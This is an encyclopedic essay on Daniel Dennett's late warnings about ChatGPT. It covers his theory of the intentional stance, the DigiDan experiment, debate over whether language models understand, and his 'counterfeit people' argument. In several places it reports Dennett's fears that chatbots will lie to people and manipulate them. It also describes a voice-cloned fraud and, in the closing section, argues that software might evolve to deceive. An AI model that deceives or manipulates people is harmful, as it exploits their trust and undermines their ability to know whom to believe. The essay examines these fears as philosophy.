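# Daniel Dennett's late interviews on ChatGPT, comprehension and trust

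## The interviews, the memoir and the ideas behind them

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who argued for some sixty years that minds are physical things with a natural history, and that science can fully explain them. He studied at Harvard with the logician W. V. Quine and at Oxford with Gilbert Ryle, and taught at Tufts University, near Boston, from the early 1970s until 2022. His best-known books are *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He was also widely known as one of the "Four Horsemen" of the New Atheism, alongside Richard Dawkins, Sam Harris and Christopher Hitchens. He had always been friendly to the idea of a thinking machine, but from May 2023 until a few weeks before he died, he warned people about ChatGPT and similar programs in an essay, talks and many interviews. He said that these programs fool people even though they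 do not comprehend what they say, and that they could destroy the trust on which civilisation rests.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the text already contains the next word. Engineers then usually train the program further so that it can hold a conversation. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, Sejnowski (2022) pointed out in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* that older language software needed a separate network for each task, while engineers can adapt one pre-trained model to a wide range of them. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could keep up a dialogue on many subjects after seeing a few examples. He noted that people were already arguing over whether such models understand what they say.

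### The ideas he brought to chatbots

Most of Dennett's remarks about chatbots grow out of his 1971 paper "Intentional Systems", which he later described as the basic move of his career. The problem came from Quine. Nobody can translate talk of beliefs and desires into the language of physics, so Quine thought that such talk either needs its own science or is empty, and he chose the second. Dennett told Warburton in *Favorite Books* that he agreed the translation was impossible but thought Quine had drawn the wrong conclusion. In Dennett's view, talk of beliefs and desires has its own rules, and the job was to find them.

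Dennett described three stances for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use only the laws of nature, which are enough to predict that an alarm clock will fall if someone lets go of it. In the design stance, we assume that a thing does what its makers designed it to do, so we expect a clock set for seven to ring at seven, whether it has springs or a chip inside. This saves a lot of effort, but the prediction goes wrong when the clock is broken. In the intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it believes and wants, and expect it to act accordingly. No one can predict a cat's behaviour from its atoms, and hardly anyone knows how its brain works, but anyone can predict that a cat that has just heard the tin opener will soon be in the kitchen, because it wants food and believes that food is there.

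Anything whose behaviour the third stance predicts well is an intentional system, including cats, people and chess programs. Dennett thought that a chess program really does, in a mild sense, want to protect its queen. In the talk *Daniel Dennett*, Epstein (2025), a philosopher who had taught alongside him at Tufts, explains that we can attribute beliefs to a thing when doing so tracks a pattern in how it organises and controls itself, and when no simpler description would do as well. Dennett applied this test to human beings too, himself included. According to O'Grady's ambivalent review, *I've Been Thinking by Daniel Dennett*, he went so far as to hold that a person knows her own beliefs better than other people's mainly because she is around herself all the time.

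The stance is also a habit, and this aspect of it matters most for ChatGPT. People adopt the stance without deciding to, even on weak cues, and fluent conversation is a strong one. In Epstein's account of Dennett's position, current systems trigger the habit so well that people attribute beliefs and motives to them without good reason.

His second idea, competence without comprehension, means doing something well without understanding why it works. A maple sheds its leaves before winter, when they would take more from the tree than they provide, but the tree doesn't know this. Dennett said in one of his last interviews that trees do things for reasons and do not have to understand them. Natural selection produced the leaf shedding by killing off trees that behaved otherwise.

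Dennett found in both Darwin and Alan Turing the idea that a process without understanding can produce excellent results. A Victorian critic had called Darwin's theory a "strange inversion of reasoning" because it attributed excellent design to a process with no intelligence. Dennett adored the phrase and told The Freethinker in December 2023 that Darwin's was the best such inversion ever. Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the principle of the computer in 1936, made a similar inversion in arithmetic. In his day a computer was a clerk who did sums for a living, and it seemed obvious that the clerk had to know what a number was. Turing broke the work into steps so simple that a machine, such as a pocket calculator, could get every sum right without any understanding of numbers.

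On Dennett's account, as O'Grady puts it, comprehension grows out of competence and ends up virtually no different from it. Dennett did not see it as a separate ingredient that people have and calculators lack. He did keep a distinction of sorts, since human beings, so far alone among species, represent reasons to themselves and argue about them. But this is a further competence, built on the others. So when he said that a chatbot has competence but lacks comprehension, he needed to explain which competences are missing, and could not simply say that it is only a machine.

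The same goes for his gradualism, the view that mind comes in degrees and has no sharp border. He told The Freethinker that consciousness is a bundle of different talents, which living things have in different mixtures, rather than a "single pearl of wonderfulness". He compared it with life, which depends on ribosomes and motor proteins that are not themselves alive. He was prepared to say that bacteria are conscious and that stones are not even slightly conscious. He had recently signed an open letter that called integrated information theory, a leading account of consciousness, pseudo-science. Some scientists object to the theory because it would make even machines a little bit conscious. Dennett thought this a bad objection because, in his view, machines can be a little bit conscious.

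Epstein adds that Dennett liked to put "sorta" in front of mental words, as in "sorta conscious", and that he never supplied a checklist for deciding whether a computer was conscious. Dennett thought that having a mind depends on what the parts of a system do, so silicon that did everything neurons do, in enough detail, would have one. Because he accepted that machines could think in principle, his late alarm about ChatGPT is more interesting than the complaints of people who never believed they could.

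### What he feared in 2017

In 2017, three years before GPT-3, Dennett published *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, on how evolution produced minds that can understand it. Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, quotes from its final chapter, on AI. Dennett feared that people would "over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools" and give them authority too early. He was not worried about superintelligent machines enslaving humanity. He thought such machines were possible in principle, but that building them was "orders of magnitude larger and more difficult" than advocates had claimed.

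This is how competence without comprehension affects the people who rely on it. A driver who follows the satnav forgets how to read a map. If software diagnoses cancers better than doctors do, medical schools may be tempted to stop teaching the skill, and then nobody might notice when the software is wrong. Maden compares this with the tractor, which took over the ploughman's labour but left the understanding to him. Dennett asked his readers how much they were dumbing themselves down.

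Dennett was already proposing fairly severe remedies in 2017. He wanted people to ridicule the cute human voices and canned jokes that companies put into their products. He wanted the law to make advertisers disclose a system's known shortcomings, as drug companies must list side effects. He also thought that anyone who creates or uses an AI that impersonates a human being should go to jail, which was again his central demand in 2023.

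In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, from the autumn of 2023, an interviewer asked Dennett whether, in the early days of AI, he would have imagined things turning out this way. He answered that large language models were largely unanticipated, "certainly by me", and that even some of the developers had no idea they would get so good so fast. The admission suggests he underestimated how quickly the field could move. It does less to weaken his worry about overestimated comprehension, which was always a claim about people. But it does make one of the remedies look quaint, because the systems he pictured in 2017 had gaps that an alert user could find and laugh at, which is harder to do with a program that can talk about nearly anything.

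### The record, May 2023 to April 2024

*The Atlantic* published Dennett's essay "The Problem With Counterfeit People" on 16 May 2023. According to its subtitle, companies that generate fake people with AI are committing "an immoral act of vandalism" and should be liable for it (shared on a mailing list five days later in De Martin (2023), *Dennett, "The Problem With Counterfeit People"*). Dennett compared the offence to counterfeiting money. At the end of the month he also signed a one-sentence public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

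The first long conversation about the essay was *Prof. Daniel Dennett* (2023), released on 4 June by Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast for people who work in the field. Its show notes, which VoiceRank reproduces, cover counterfeit people, the intentional stance and the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Dennett finished by asking for legal and technical barriers. On 24 July the actor Alan Alda released an interview with Dennett, "Fake People Aren't Funny", on his podcast *Clear + Vivid*.

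*The New York Times* followed on 25 August with an interview by David Marchese. The biologist Jerry Coyne excerpted it in Why Evolution Is True's *Dan Dennett* (2023), but left out the answers about AI because the subject bores him. Marchese asked what philosophers could usefully do when truth seemed to be in a shambles. Dennett brought up the phrase "post-epistemic" world, which he took from Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist. He then said that he could not follow Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's last theorem, but believed it because other mathematicians had checked it and agreed that it was right. The story is about how much of what anyone knows rests on other people, and it was evidently on his mind that autumn. He told it to Warburton in September and again in October, in Prospect's *There are plenty of philosophers who would drum me out* (2023), where he added that Wiles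 himself could not have been sure without the other mathematicians.

In September, Dennett also gave a talk in Santa Fe. Just after returning, he told Tufts Now that its whole point had been to "scare the bejesus" out of the audience. This was almost certainly the conference talk that the organisers, Dent (2023), had announced for that month under the calmer title "Artificial Intelligence: Current Realities and Future Perspectives". They asked whether we still control our thinking tools or the tools control us, and said the talk would cover benefits as well as risks. With his permission, they also advertised it with a fake portrait of him from the image generator Midjourney, with a background in the style of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

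*Consciousness, free will, and AI* (Falk, 2023), a career-spanning interview for Australia's ABC Radio National, appeared on 28 September. The Tufts Now interview followed on 2 October, and the memoir, *I've Been Thinking*, a day later. In the Tufts Now interview, Dennett said he had given almost all his energy to the subject for some months. He called himself an alarmist with every reason to be alarmed. He said he could see no flaw in his argument and would be grateful to anyone who could show him he was wrong.

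After that Dennett gave many interviews, as authors with a new book do. Tufts University's *Reviews, interviews, and videos* lists about twenty appearances between July 2023 and March 2024, including a French interview on the coming "wave" of artificial intelligence and one that covers "Human AI Clones". He went on The David Pakman Show (2024) on 6 March to discuss AI and the decline of religion. He said that he raised the danger with basically every audience he got. That is a slight exaggeration, at least judging by the printed interviews, since the Prospect profile doesn't mention AI and The Freethinker's edited transcript mentions machines only in connection with consciousness.

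The physicist Brian Keating recorded a conversation with Dennett a few weeks before Dennett died on 19 April 2024, but had not yet released it when he died. Keating believed it was Dennett's last podcast. In the transcript on Podchaser (2024), Dennett warns that machines will fascinate and lie to people, who will become puppets and no longer know whom to trust. Other parts of the conversation are friendlier to AI. Dennett said that brains are computers of a kind, though very unlike digital ones, and that a digital computer could in principle simulate one. He thought language models might be valuable as a source of odd ideas that no human would think of, as long as people still did most of the testing. He wanted to keep them as "smart machines, not artificial colleagues". The BBC published a conversation from the previous December on 22 April, and *The Spectator* followed on 27 April.

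### The memoir

*I've Been Thinking* describes how Dennett came to his ideas, and AI appears in it mostly through the people he argued and worked with. O'Grady mentions his friendly arguments and collaborations with Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two pioneers of AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and with Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who edited *The Mind's I* with him. She also notes that he designed "robust" software for professors who were afraid of computers. One chapter is on the Curricular Software Studio and another is on "The Turing test as more than a thought experiment". Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine that can pass for a human being in conversation should count as thinking.

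Dennett had some first-hand experience of how hard it was to build intelligent machines. In the 1990s he worked with colleagues on a robot called Cog, which he described in his essay collection *Brainchildren*. An unimpressed blogger, in Steve Reads' *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010), found few hard results in the book beyond some robots failing the Turing test, a design for Cog that nobody had yet built, and a trip to Kenya. That experience makes it more understandable that Dennett did not foresee ChatGPT.

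The reviewers say little about the AI systems of 2023. In Kirkus Reviews' *I'VE BEEN THINKING*, the reviewer says on the subject only that Dennett openly shares his scepticism about artificial intelligence. Hofstadter says more in the reminiscence that opens the later paperback. He remembers Dennett as "deeply alarmed" by the race to build machines that could rival the human mind, and aghast at deepfakes.

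The prologue to *I've Been Thinking* (Dennett, 2023) doesn't mention chatbots, but it helps to explain Dennett's alarm. It reprints a short piece he wrote in hospital in 2006, two weeks after a nine-hour operation to replace part of his aorta. Religious friends had told him that they were praying for him. He preferred to thank the people who had saved his life, including the journal editors and referees who had checked the science behind the operation. He would meet almost none of them, and he knew that he was alive because he could rely on strangers. He admired medicine's habit of checking and rechecking, and of asking "What if I'm wrong?"

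John Danaher, a philosopher who writes about technology, has a more personal explanation. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* he draws on the memoir to suggest that part of Dennett's unease may have come from an experiment by Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's works, as they report in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*. But Dennett was asking for jail sentences in 2017, before GPT-3 existed, so the experiment can at most have strengthened a fear he already had.

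## Whether language models understand what they say

Dennett told Alan Alda in the summer of 2023 that current AI systems were quite stupid, did not comprehend what they said and were not agents. He thought comprehension grows out of competence, so this was a claim about what the programs of the day could not yet do. The year before, he had identified the missing ability as autonomous action, in a written answer to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, who asked whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. He wrote that the best way to make one was still to "have a baby". Engineers had already built "digital boxes of truths that can generate more truths", but in his view these machines had no beliefs because they were not autonomous agents and could not act on them.

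A driver who believes that the bridge is out takes another road. A language model can produce the sentence "the bridge is out", but it isn't travelling anywhere, and the sentence affects only the text that follows.

None of this conflicts with his remark that machines can be "a little bit conscious". He told The Freethinker that even something that only reacts to its surroundings may have one important ingredient of consciousness. Following a conversation takes much more than that one ingredient, but engineers might add the others. According to the notes in Schmidt (2024), *Dr. Daniel Dennett*, his first main point in a talk to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, dated March 2024, was about whether ChatGPT and similar models will ever reach "real understanding". The note contains an extra negative, but he was almost certainly resisting the view that they never will.

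John Searle imagined a man in a room who gives answers in Chinese without understanding any of them. He concluded that no program could understand anything just by running, however well it performed. Dennett thought Searle was wrong "for very important reasons". His usual reply was that the man is only one part of the system, and nobody expects a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head to understand Chinese either. In the Air Force talk he brought up the "zimbo", an imaginary creature that behaves and monitors itself just as a person does but supposedly isn't conscious. He said a conscious human has no "special sauce" that the zimbo lacks.

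He was just as impatient with the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that no algorithm could do what a human mind does. Dennett told Keating that this was "malarkey". He argued that computers play very good chess by running one of the countless algorithms for playing it pretty well, even though there is no feasible algorithm for perfect chess, and that mathematicians also work without a method that guarantees the truth.

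Searle could still deny that a program understands mathematics, however many theorems it proved. Dennett's claim depends on what the programs can do, so new programs could make it false.

### Neurons that work for a living

Keating asked whether a language model could ever reach human level without a body. Dennett answered mainly by explaining how brains differ from computers. A digital computer depends on vast numbers of identical, synchronized parts, whereas no two neurons are exactly alike, and they don't all work on the same timescale. He said a digital computer could still simulate a brain, but it would take a great deal of time and energy.

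Dennett also drew on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who calls computers parasitic. People supply their power, so circuits have never had to keep themselves alive. Deacon thinks this led engineers to explore the wrong part of the space of possible designs. Neurons, as Dennett put it, are "working for a living", and they die if they fail to connect. When part of a brain dies, other neurons that need work take over its tasks without a central controller to assign them.

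This explains well enough why a chatbot has nothing at stake in a conversation, but it is weaker as an argument that a chatbot understands nothing. Dennett granted that a computer could simulate the whole competition among neurons, and simulated neurons don't have to obtain energy to survive. So understanding must depend on the organisation that the struggle for energy produced in brains, and some other process might produce it too. Training a network is also a kind of selection, as it strengthens the connections that help the network predict and weakens others. Deacon's point is a reason to doubt that training will produce a full mind, but only the results can settle whether it does.

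### "We're all cherry pickers"

Keating then asked whether an AI could come up with a truly new law of physics, as Einstein did when the thought that a person in free fall feels no gravity led him to general relativity. Dennett said it could, because all learning, invention and discovery is a matter of generate and test, which means producing many candidates and choosing the ones that deserve more work. "We're all cherry pickers," he said. Many possible thoughts compete in a person's head, and most are discarded before the person says them or even fully thinks them.

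Dennett thought language models could be very good fountains of ideas because they are unlike us. Chopin could have heard a Gershwin tune perfectly well, but it would never have occurred to him to write one. Similarly, some good ideas may never occur to any human, but a program that has digested the internet in its own peculiar way might stumble on them. He said people would still have to test the ideas, then corrected himself and said the AIs "can do some testing" too.

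The idea occupied him for much of his last year. Tufts University's *Publications* page lists a draft called "We are all cherry-pickers", dated 19 June 2023, and cherry-picking in AI was the subject of the Air Force talk. The draft may be his contribution to *Anna's AI Anthology* (2024), which credits him as an author and appeared five months after he died.

Dennett had long ranked kinds of minds by how they use generate and test. The philosopher Keith Frankish describes the scheme in *What are large language models doing?* (2024), a chapter of the same anthology. Darwinian creatures, at the bottom, are born with fixed responses, and only natural selection tests them, by killing the creatures whose responses are bad. Skinnerian creatures try things out and learn from what happens. Popperian creatures can work out the likely consequences of an action before they try it, so they can reject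 a bad idea without acting on it. Gregorian creatures also have language and other tools that they inherit from their culture.

With each step up, a creature does more of its own testing. On this view, comprehending something largely means being able to tell good ideas about it from bad ones without waiting for the world to test them. If people have to do nearly all the testing for a language model, it makes sense to say that they also do most of the comprehending.

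### An artificial Dennett

Schwitzgebel and colleagues wanted to find out how good a language model's answers are when nobody selects the best ones. In March 2022, they gave GPT-3 extra training on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God, then put the same questions to the trained model, which they called DigiDan. They collected four of its answers to each question and trimmed them to about the length of Dennett's. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that was potentially offensive, but none for poor quality.

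The judges saw all five answers to a question and had to pick the human one, so guessing would score 20%. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, though the researchers had expected at least 80%. The 302 readers of Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog scored 48%. The 98 ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, scored 24%, which was not reliably better than chance.

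The test's design made the machine seem harder to tell from Dennett than it was. The machine gave four answers to every question, and an expert got a question wrong if any one of them seemed more like Dennett than his own answer did. The researchers had refused to pick out the machine's best answers, but the experts in effect did so when they chose among them. When the experts rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how much it sounded like Dennett, his own answers averaged 3.73 and the machine's 2.34. No expert chose any of the nine weakest machine answers. In one of these, the machine wrote that you can't treat a dog badly and, in the next sentence, that you can, which a writer checking each sentence against the last would have noticed.

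The ordinary participants, however, gave the two kinds of answer almost identical ratings. The program was not just copying Dennett's text. The researchers searched its answers for runs of six or more words from his works and found 21, nearly all stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question".

GPT-3 could produce new paragraphs that passed for philosophy, and sometimes for Dennett's own, but this doesn't show that it understood them. A paragraph of about a hundred words gives a reader little chance to tell whether its writer understood it, and nobody could ask DigiDan a follow-up question. Schwitzgebel and colleagues said that their experiment was not a Turing test, and they assumed that experts would have recognized the program in a real conversation. They concluded that DigiDan has no opinions about consciousness, God or animal suffering.

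On the question about robots, only five of the 25 experts picked Dennett's answer, which was about having a baby, while eleven picked a machine answer saying that some existing robots already have beliefs. The machine's answer fit Dennett's earlier work, since he had spent years arguing that even a chess program has beliefs. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, calls it arguably truer to Dennett's works than Dennett's own answer. He thinks Dennett had grown much more sceptical about AI by the end of his career. In 1987 Dennett held that a thing has beliefs if treating it as a believer is a good way to predict it. By 2023, Schwitzgebel suggests, Dennett may have thought that a true believer must at least be a Popperian creature.

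The change was probably smaller than that. In July 2022 Dennett wrote to the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he still insisted that chess computers are agents of sorts, though very limited ones, with beliefs about where the pieces are. A chess program can at least act on its beliefs, though only on a chessboard. It is less obvious what a language model could act on or want.

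### Beliefs without desires

Some philosophers and computer scientists have used Dennett's theory to argue for a more favourable view of language models' understanding. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, point out that nobody has directly observed understanding in a machine or another person. If we see someone running towards a bus stop, we suppose he wants to catch the bus, and we can then predict that he will wave to the driver. They argue that we attribute understanding for the same reason, because it makes behaviour intelligible. If we replaced the man in the Chinese room with someone who knows Chinese, people outside would notice no difference. Van Dijk and colleagues accuse Searle's followers of appealing to "real" understanding without explaining what it is.

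They think it is reasonable to say that a language model knows or confuses something when saying so helps us use it, but add that scientists may want more from a theory than everyday usefulness. They also cite evidence about what happens inside the models. Researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in a board game and found that it represented the state of the board internally. Other researchers found that models represent colour words in a pattern that matches how people see colours. These findings make it harder to argue that a system trained to predict words can have no model of the world.

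Dennett could have accepted most of this argument and still asked for much more behavioural evidence. According to Epstein, he fully supported the Turing test, but only if it lasted months and covered a wide range of subjects. The machine would have to remember earlier meetings, draw on things it had seen and done, and change its mind when corrected. Dennett thought that a machine could not pass such a test without perception, memory and control of its own actions. A fluent answer to one question is much weaker evidence of understanding than passing that test would be.

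Frankish makes the most careful attempt to apply the intentional stance to language models. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac married, whether he was in Rome that day, and where his bride was. He also asked where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to visit the town where her favourite author married. The answers were consistent, and Frankish says that the only way to predict them was to credit ChatGPT with the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. By this standard, ChatGPT has millions of beliefs, though they are not always stable. In another trial, it said the wedding took place in Paris.

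Frankish took the example from Dennett, who had used it in the 1970s. A character in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* reads in the newspaper that Balzac was married in Berdichev, and Dennett could never forget the sentence. He would have bet on it in a quiz, but it had no connection with anything else he did. Dennett called such an attitude an opinion, to distinguish it from an ordinary belief. A person can hold an opinion about quarks while hardly knowing what a quark is. Frankish thinks the beliefs of language models are rather like this.

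Frankish credits a language model with only one desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player has to produce replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Under the intentional stance, we credit a thing with the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and he sees no needs that a language model could meet by informing or advising anyone. On his view, it says that Balzac married in Berdychiv because that is a good move in the game, not because it wants to tell anyone about Balzac. He concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a great deal and want almost nothing.

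Frankish, citing the memoir, reports that Dennett approved of this line. If so, Dennett did not object to the idea that a chatbot has beliefs of a kind, despite what he had written in 2022. His objection was that those beliefs do so little. Frankish compares a language model to a penthouse without the lower floors. It has the machinery of explicit, verbal reasoning, but not the older abilities that people and other animals use to decide what is worth reasoning about.

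### What the models have done since

By 2024 it was already hard to show with an ordinary comprehension test that a language model didn't understand text. Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani gave GPT-4 a standard test that includes questions about what the text only implies (*Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans*, 2024). GPT-4 did slightly better than people, but not significantly so, since people also do very well on the test.

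The results of 2026 are a much bigger problem for Dennett's claim. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with the help of AI.

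Dennett admired Darwin for showing that a process with no understanding can produce excellent designs, so he could hardly treat an excellent result as proof of understanding. One answer open to him was that the models may only generate proofs and calculations in huge numbers, while something else throws out the bad ones.

This answer doesn't work very well for the physics problems. The model gave an answer rather than wild ideas for physicists to sort through, and when it disagreed with the experts, they sometimes had to correct their work. Finding such mistakes is a form of testing, and in 2024 Dennett still expected people to do most of the testing. A maple sheds its leaves at the right time, but it can't find the mistake in a botanist's explanation of why. People did choose the problems, which were well defined, and had to confirm that the model was right. But physics students also work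 on problems set by someone else, and we don't conclude from this that they understand no physics.

Dennett had spent decades attacking Searle's position that real comprehension is something beyond all these abilities, so he could not use it as a reply. If comprehension comes in degrees and consists of competences, then a system that can solve new problems in a subject and catch experts' mistakes understands a good deal of that subject. He might have said it "sorta" understands. His unqualified claim that language models don't comprehend what they say was defensible when he made it about the chatbots of 2023, but by his own standards it is no longer true of the best models in mathematics and physics.

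His claim that they are not agents has lasted somewhat better. Frankish could explain everything a chatbot did by its desire to play the chat game because all it did was produce text. He allowed that people need richer explanations, since what they say is connected to everything else they do. Companies now run language models as agents that operate a computer, keep notes and spend hours trying to get software to work. The easiest way to predict such an agent is to suppose that it wants the software to work and believes the fault is in a certain file. It acts on that belief by opening the file. This meets the condition Dennett set in 2022 at least as well as a chess program does, and in a much larger world than a chessboard. But the agent's goal still comes from its training and from the person who gave it the job, and it doesn't have to obtain its own electricity, so in that respect it is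 still much closer to the chess program than to the baby.

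## Why Dennett called chatbots counterfeit people

What worried Dennett most about chatbots was that they can sound like people who understand, whatever they actually understand. In his *Atlantic* essay he compared such programs to counterfeit money. A forged banknote cheats the shopkeeper who accepts it and gives other shopkeepers a reason to doubt good notes. Dennett argued that societies have always treated forgery as a very serious crime because it undermines a trust that everyone needs. According to excerpts in *Dennett on AI*, from the philosophy news site Daily Nous, he thought AI now allowed anyone to make fake people who "can pass for real in many of the new digital environments".

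Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, doubts the history behind the comparison. He is a former student of Dennett's and had commented on a draft of the essay. He thinks forgery mainly hurt the sovereign, who lost some control over the currency, and that it sometimes helped trade when gold and silver coins were scarce. One of his readers, Tim Worstall, added that some forgers used cheap metal, which cheated anyone who took the coin. Others used the right metal but struck the coins outside the royal mint, which cheated only the king, who took a share of the metal as his fee. A fake person might likewise lack something that real people have, or it might have everything that matters and merely come from the wrong place.

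Dennett used the term "counterfeit people" for chatbots that pose as humans and for deepfakes, which are fake recordings or videos of people. It is less clear whether he meant to include every chatbot that talks like a human.

Suppose a woman answers the phone and hears her son asking for money, but a fraudster has cloned his voice. This is a clear counterfeit. She is wrong about who is speaking, and the fraud works only because she trusts her son. The fraudster may be typing every word, in which case a real person is on the line, but not her son.

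An assistant that says it is an AI is like a banknote with "specimen" printed across it, which isn't a forgery. Dennett wanted AI products to carry this kind of label, so he could hardly object to a chatbot that does. He might still have worried that someone may read the label and trust the program as she would a friend, because he thought the habit of treating a fluent talker as a person was "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that the habit is often useful and causes problems only when it leads people to trust counterfeit people.

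The comparison with counterfeit money is weakest for a companion app whose user knows it is software. Nobody has lied to him about its origin. If anything is fake, it is the affection, since the program tells him it missed him when it probably didn't. But someone who keeps a banknote he knows is fake hasn't been cheated. Dennett's other fear still applies to this user. Dennett also warned in the essay that counterfeit people would exploit our fears and anxieties and talk us into things, and a program can do that even to someone who knows what it is.

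### What is there to fake?

The main objection to the essay comes from Dennett's own philosophy. He had argued since 1971 that if it is useful to treat something as having beliefs and desires, then it has them. The philosopher Tim Sommers asked what, on that view, is left to be fake. A commenter at Daily Nous imagined a reader who finds it useful to treat counterfeit people as real and tells Dennett so. Another complained that Dennett had offered the same criterion for forty years and now owed everyone a new one that could separate real cases from counterfeits.

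Dennett had also once defended counterfeits. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, Dennett (1994) mocked "origin chauvinism", his name for the belief that a thing is better or worse only because of where it came from. He wrote that a perfect imitation of a wine is as good a wine as the original, and that a fake Cézanne is as good as a genuine one if experts can't tell them apart. He then imagined an atom-for-atom copy of a human being, "an artifactual counterfeit of you". The copy might have no legal right to your belongings, but he thought it was nonsense to deny that it was a conscious, living person.

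These were perfect copies, however, and a chatbot copies only what people say. Dennett also accepted in 1994 that the law has good reasons to care about origins, because people's rights can depend on them. A vineyard's owner can object to a perfect imitation that carries the vineyard's name, even if nobody can taste the difference.

Other commenters at Daily Nous defended Dennett more directly. One pointed out that he was worried about counterfeit people and had never said that every intentional system is a person. Schliesser agrees that a thing can have beliefs without being a person, so he doesn't press the objection himself. *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* starts from Dennett's attack on philosophical zombies, such as the unconscious zimbo, and asks whether he had now accepted that they exist. After corresponding with Dennett, its author decided that he had not,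 because he allowed for conscious beings that are not persons.

Dennett was partly to blame for the confusion, because in the essay he described treating a talking thing "as a person" as though it were the same as taking the intentional stance. He had distinguished the two more carefully in the 1970s, when he was willing to take the stance towards things that are not people, such as a potted ivy.

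His reply to Sommers was that language models lack higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, and so they are not persons.

### What a person needs

The reply makes sense only in light of a much older paper, Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), which sets out six conditions that anything must meet to be a person. Three of them are that it must be rational, it must have beliefs and desires, and others must be able to treat it as rational and as having beliefs and desires. These three go together, and anything that meets them is an intentional system. They are very easy to meet. Even ivy just about meets them, because we can predict that it will grow round a corner if we suppose that it wants the light.

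A person must also be able to take the same attitude towards others, which requires beliefs and desires about *their* beliefs and desires. A dog that begs for supper may not qualify, because it may have learned only that begging makes supper appear and have no beliefs about what its master thinks.

Dennett relied on the philosopher Paul Grice in arguing that language requires still more. If a man leaves some broken china where his wife will see it, she may work out that their daughter broke it, but he hasn't told her so. To tell her, he must intend her to recognise what he is trying to get her to believe. Dennett thought people did not really communicate with the computers of the 1970s, because a programmer could get a result from the machine without it recognising any of his intentions.

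The last condition is a special kind of self-consciousness that involves higher-order desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a person must be able to want a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. He called a creature that has desires but never wants this a "wanton", and thought all nonhuman animals and small children were wantons. Dennett could think of no plausible counterexample. He added that a person acts on such a desire by treating herself as she would treat somebody else, with arguments, threats or bribes. To do this, she must be able to say what her motives are.

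Dennett connected this with responsibility. We hold people responsible because they can give reasons and listen to them, so we can argue them out of a bad plan. This helps explain what a counterfeit person lacks. If a friend promises to repay a loan and is then tempted not to, we can remind him, and he may feel ashamed and pay. A chatbot of 2023 could type the same promise, but no one could shame it into keeping its word.

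This answer to Sommers works because a thing can have beliefs without being a person. Dennett had said so decades before anyone accused him of changing his mind.

But the philosopher David Wilson noted that Dennett used the same practical test to decide whether something has a higher-order desire as he did for ordinary beliefs. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post, discusses F. C. Young's objection that once we treat something as an intentional system, we have no reason to stop at any particular level. If so, a chatbot would have higher-order desires whenever someone found it helpful to credit it with them.

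Dennett followed a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, and credited a thing only with the simplest beliefs and desires that account for its behaviour. A chatbot may write that it wishes it were less eager to please, but we don't need a higher-order desire to explain this, because people write such sentences and the program has learned to write as they do. Under this rule, it is fairly easy to deny that the chatbots of 2023 had higher-order desires.

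Requiring higher-order desires would not exclude every machine. Suppose that, without being asked to change, an AI agent noticed that it kept agreeing with people who were wrong, wrote itself a note arguing against the habit, and then began to disagree with them. If we could best predict its behaviour by supposing that it wanted to be less agreeable, then by Dennett's standards it would want that. He could no longer call it a fake for lacking higher-order desires, and calling it a fake because a company built it would be origin chauvinism. If it told someone it was human, it would still be lying, but its higher-order desires would be real.

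Dennett could not have settled such a case by looking for the exact point at which a machine becomes a person. He wrote in 1976 that nothing fully meets the six conditions, and that any "passing grade" would be arbitrary. He preferred to avoid the problem, and argued in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019) that we should not create conscious, humanoid agents at all, but build something more like oracles, with no conscience and no fear of death.

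### Feral software

A forger intends to deceive people. Even if a chatbot has no such intention, Dennett thought that evolution could make it good at deception.

His 1976 paper gives an example of deception in nature. Some birds that nest near the ground pretend to have a broken wing when a predator approaches, and the predator follows them away from the nest. The trick works by giving the predator a false belief, but the bird doesn't have to think about what the predator believes. The behaviour spread because birds that did it saved more of their young.

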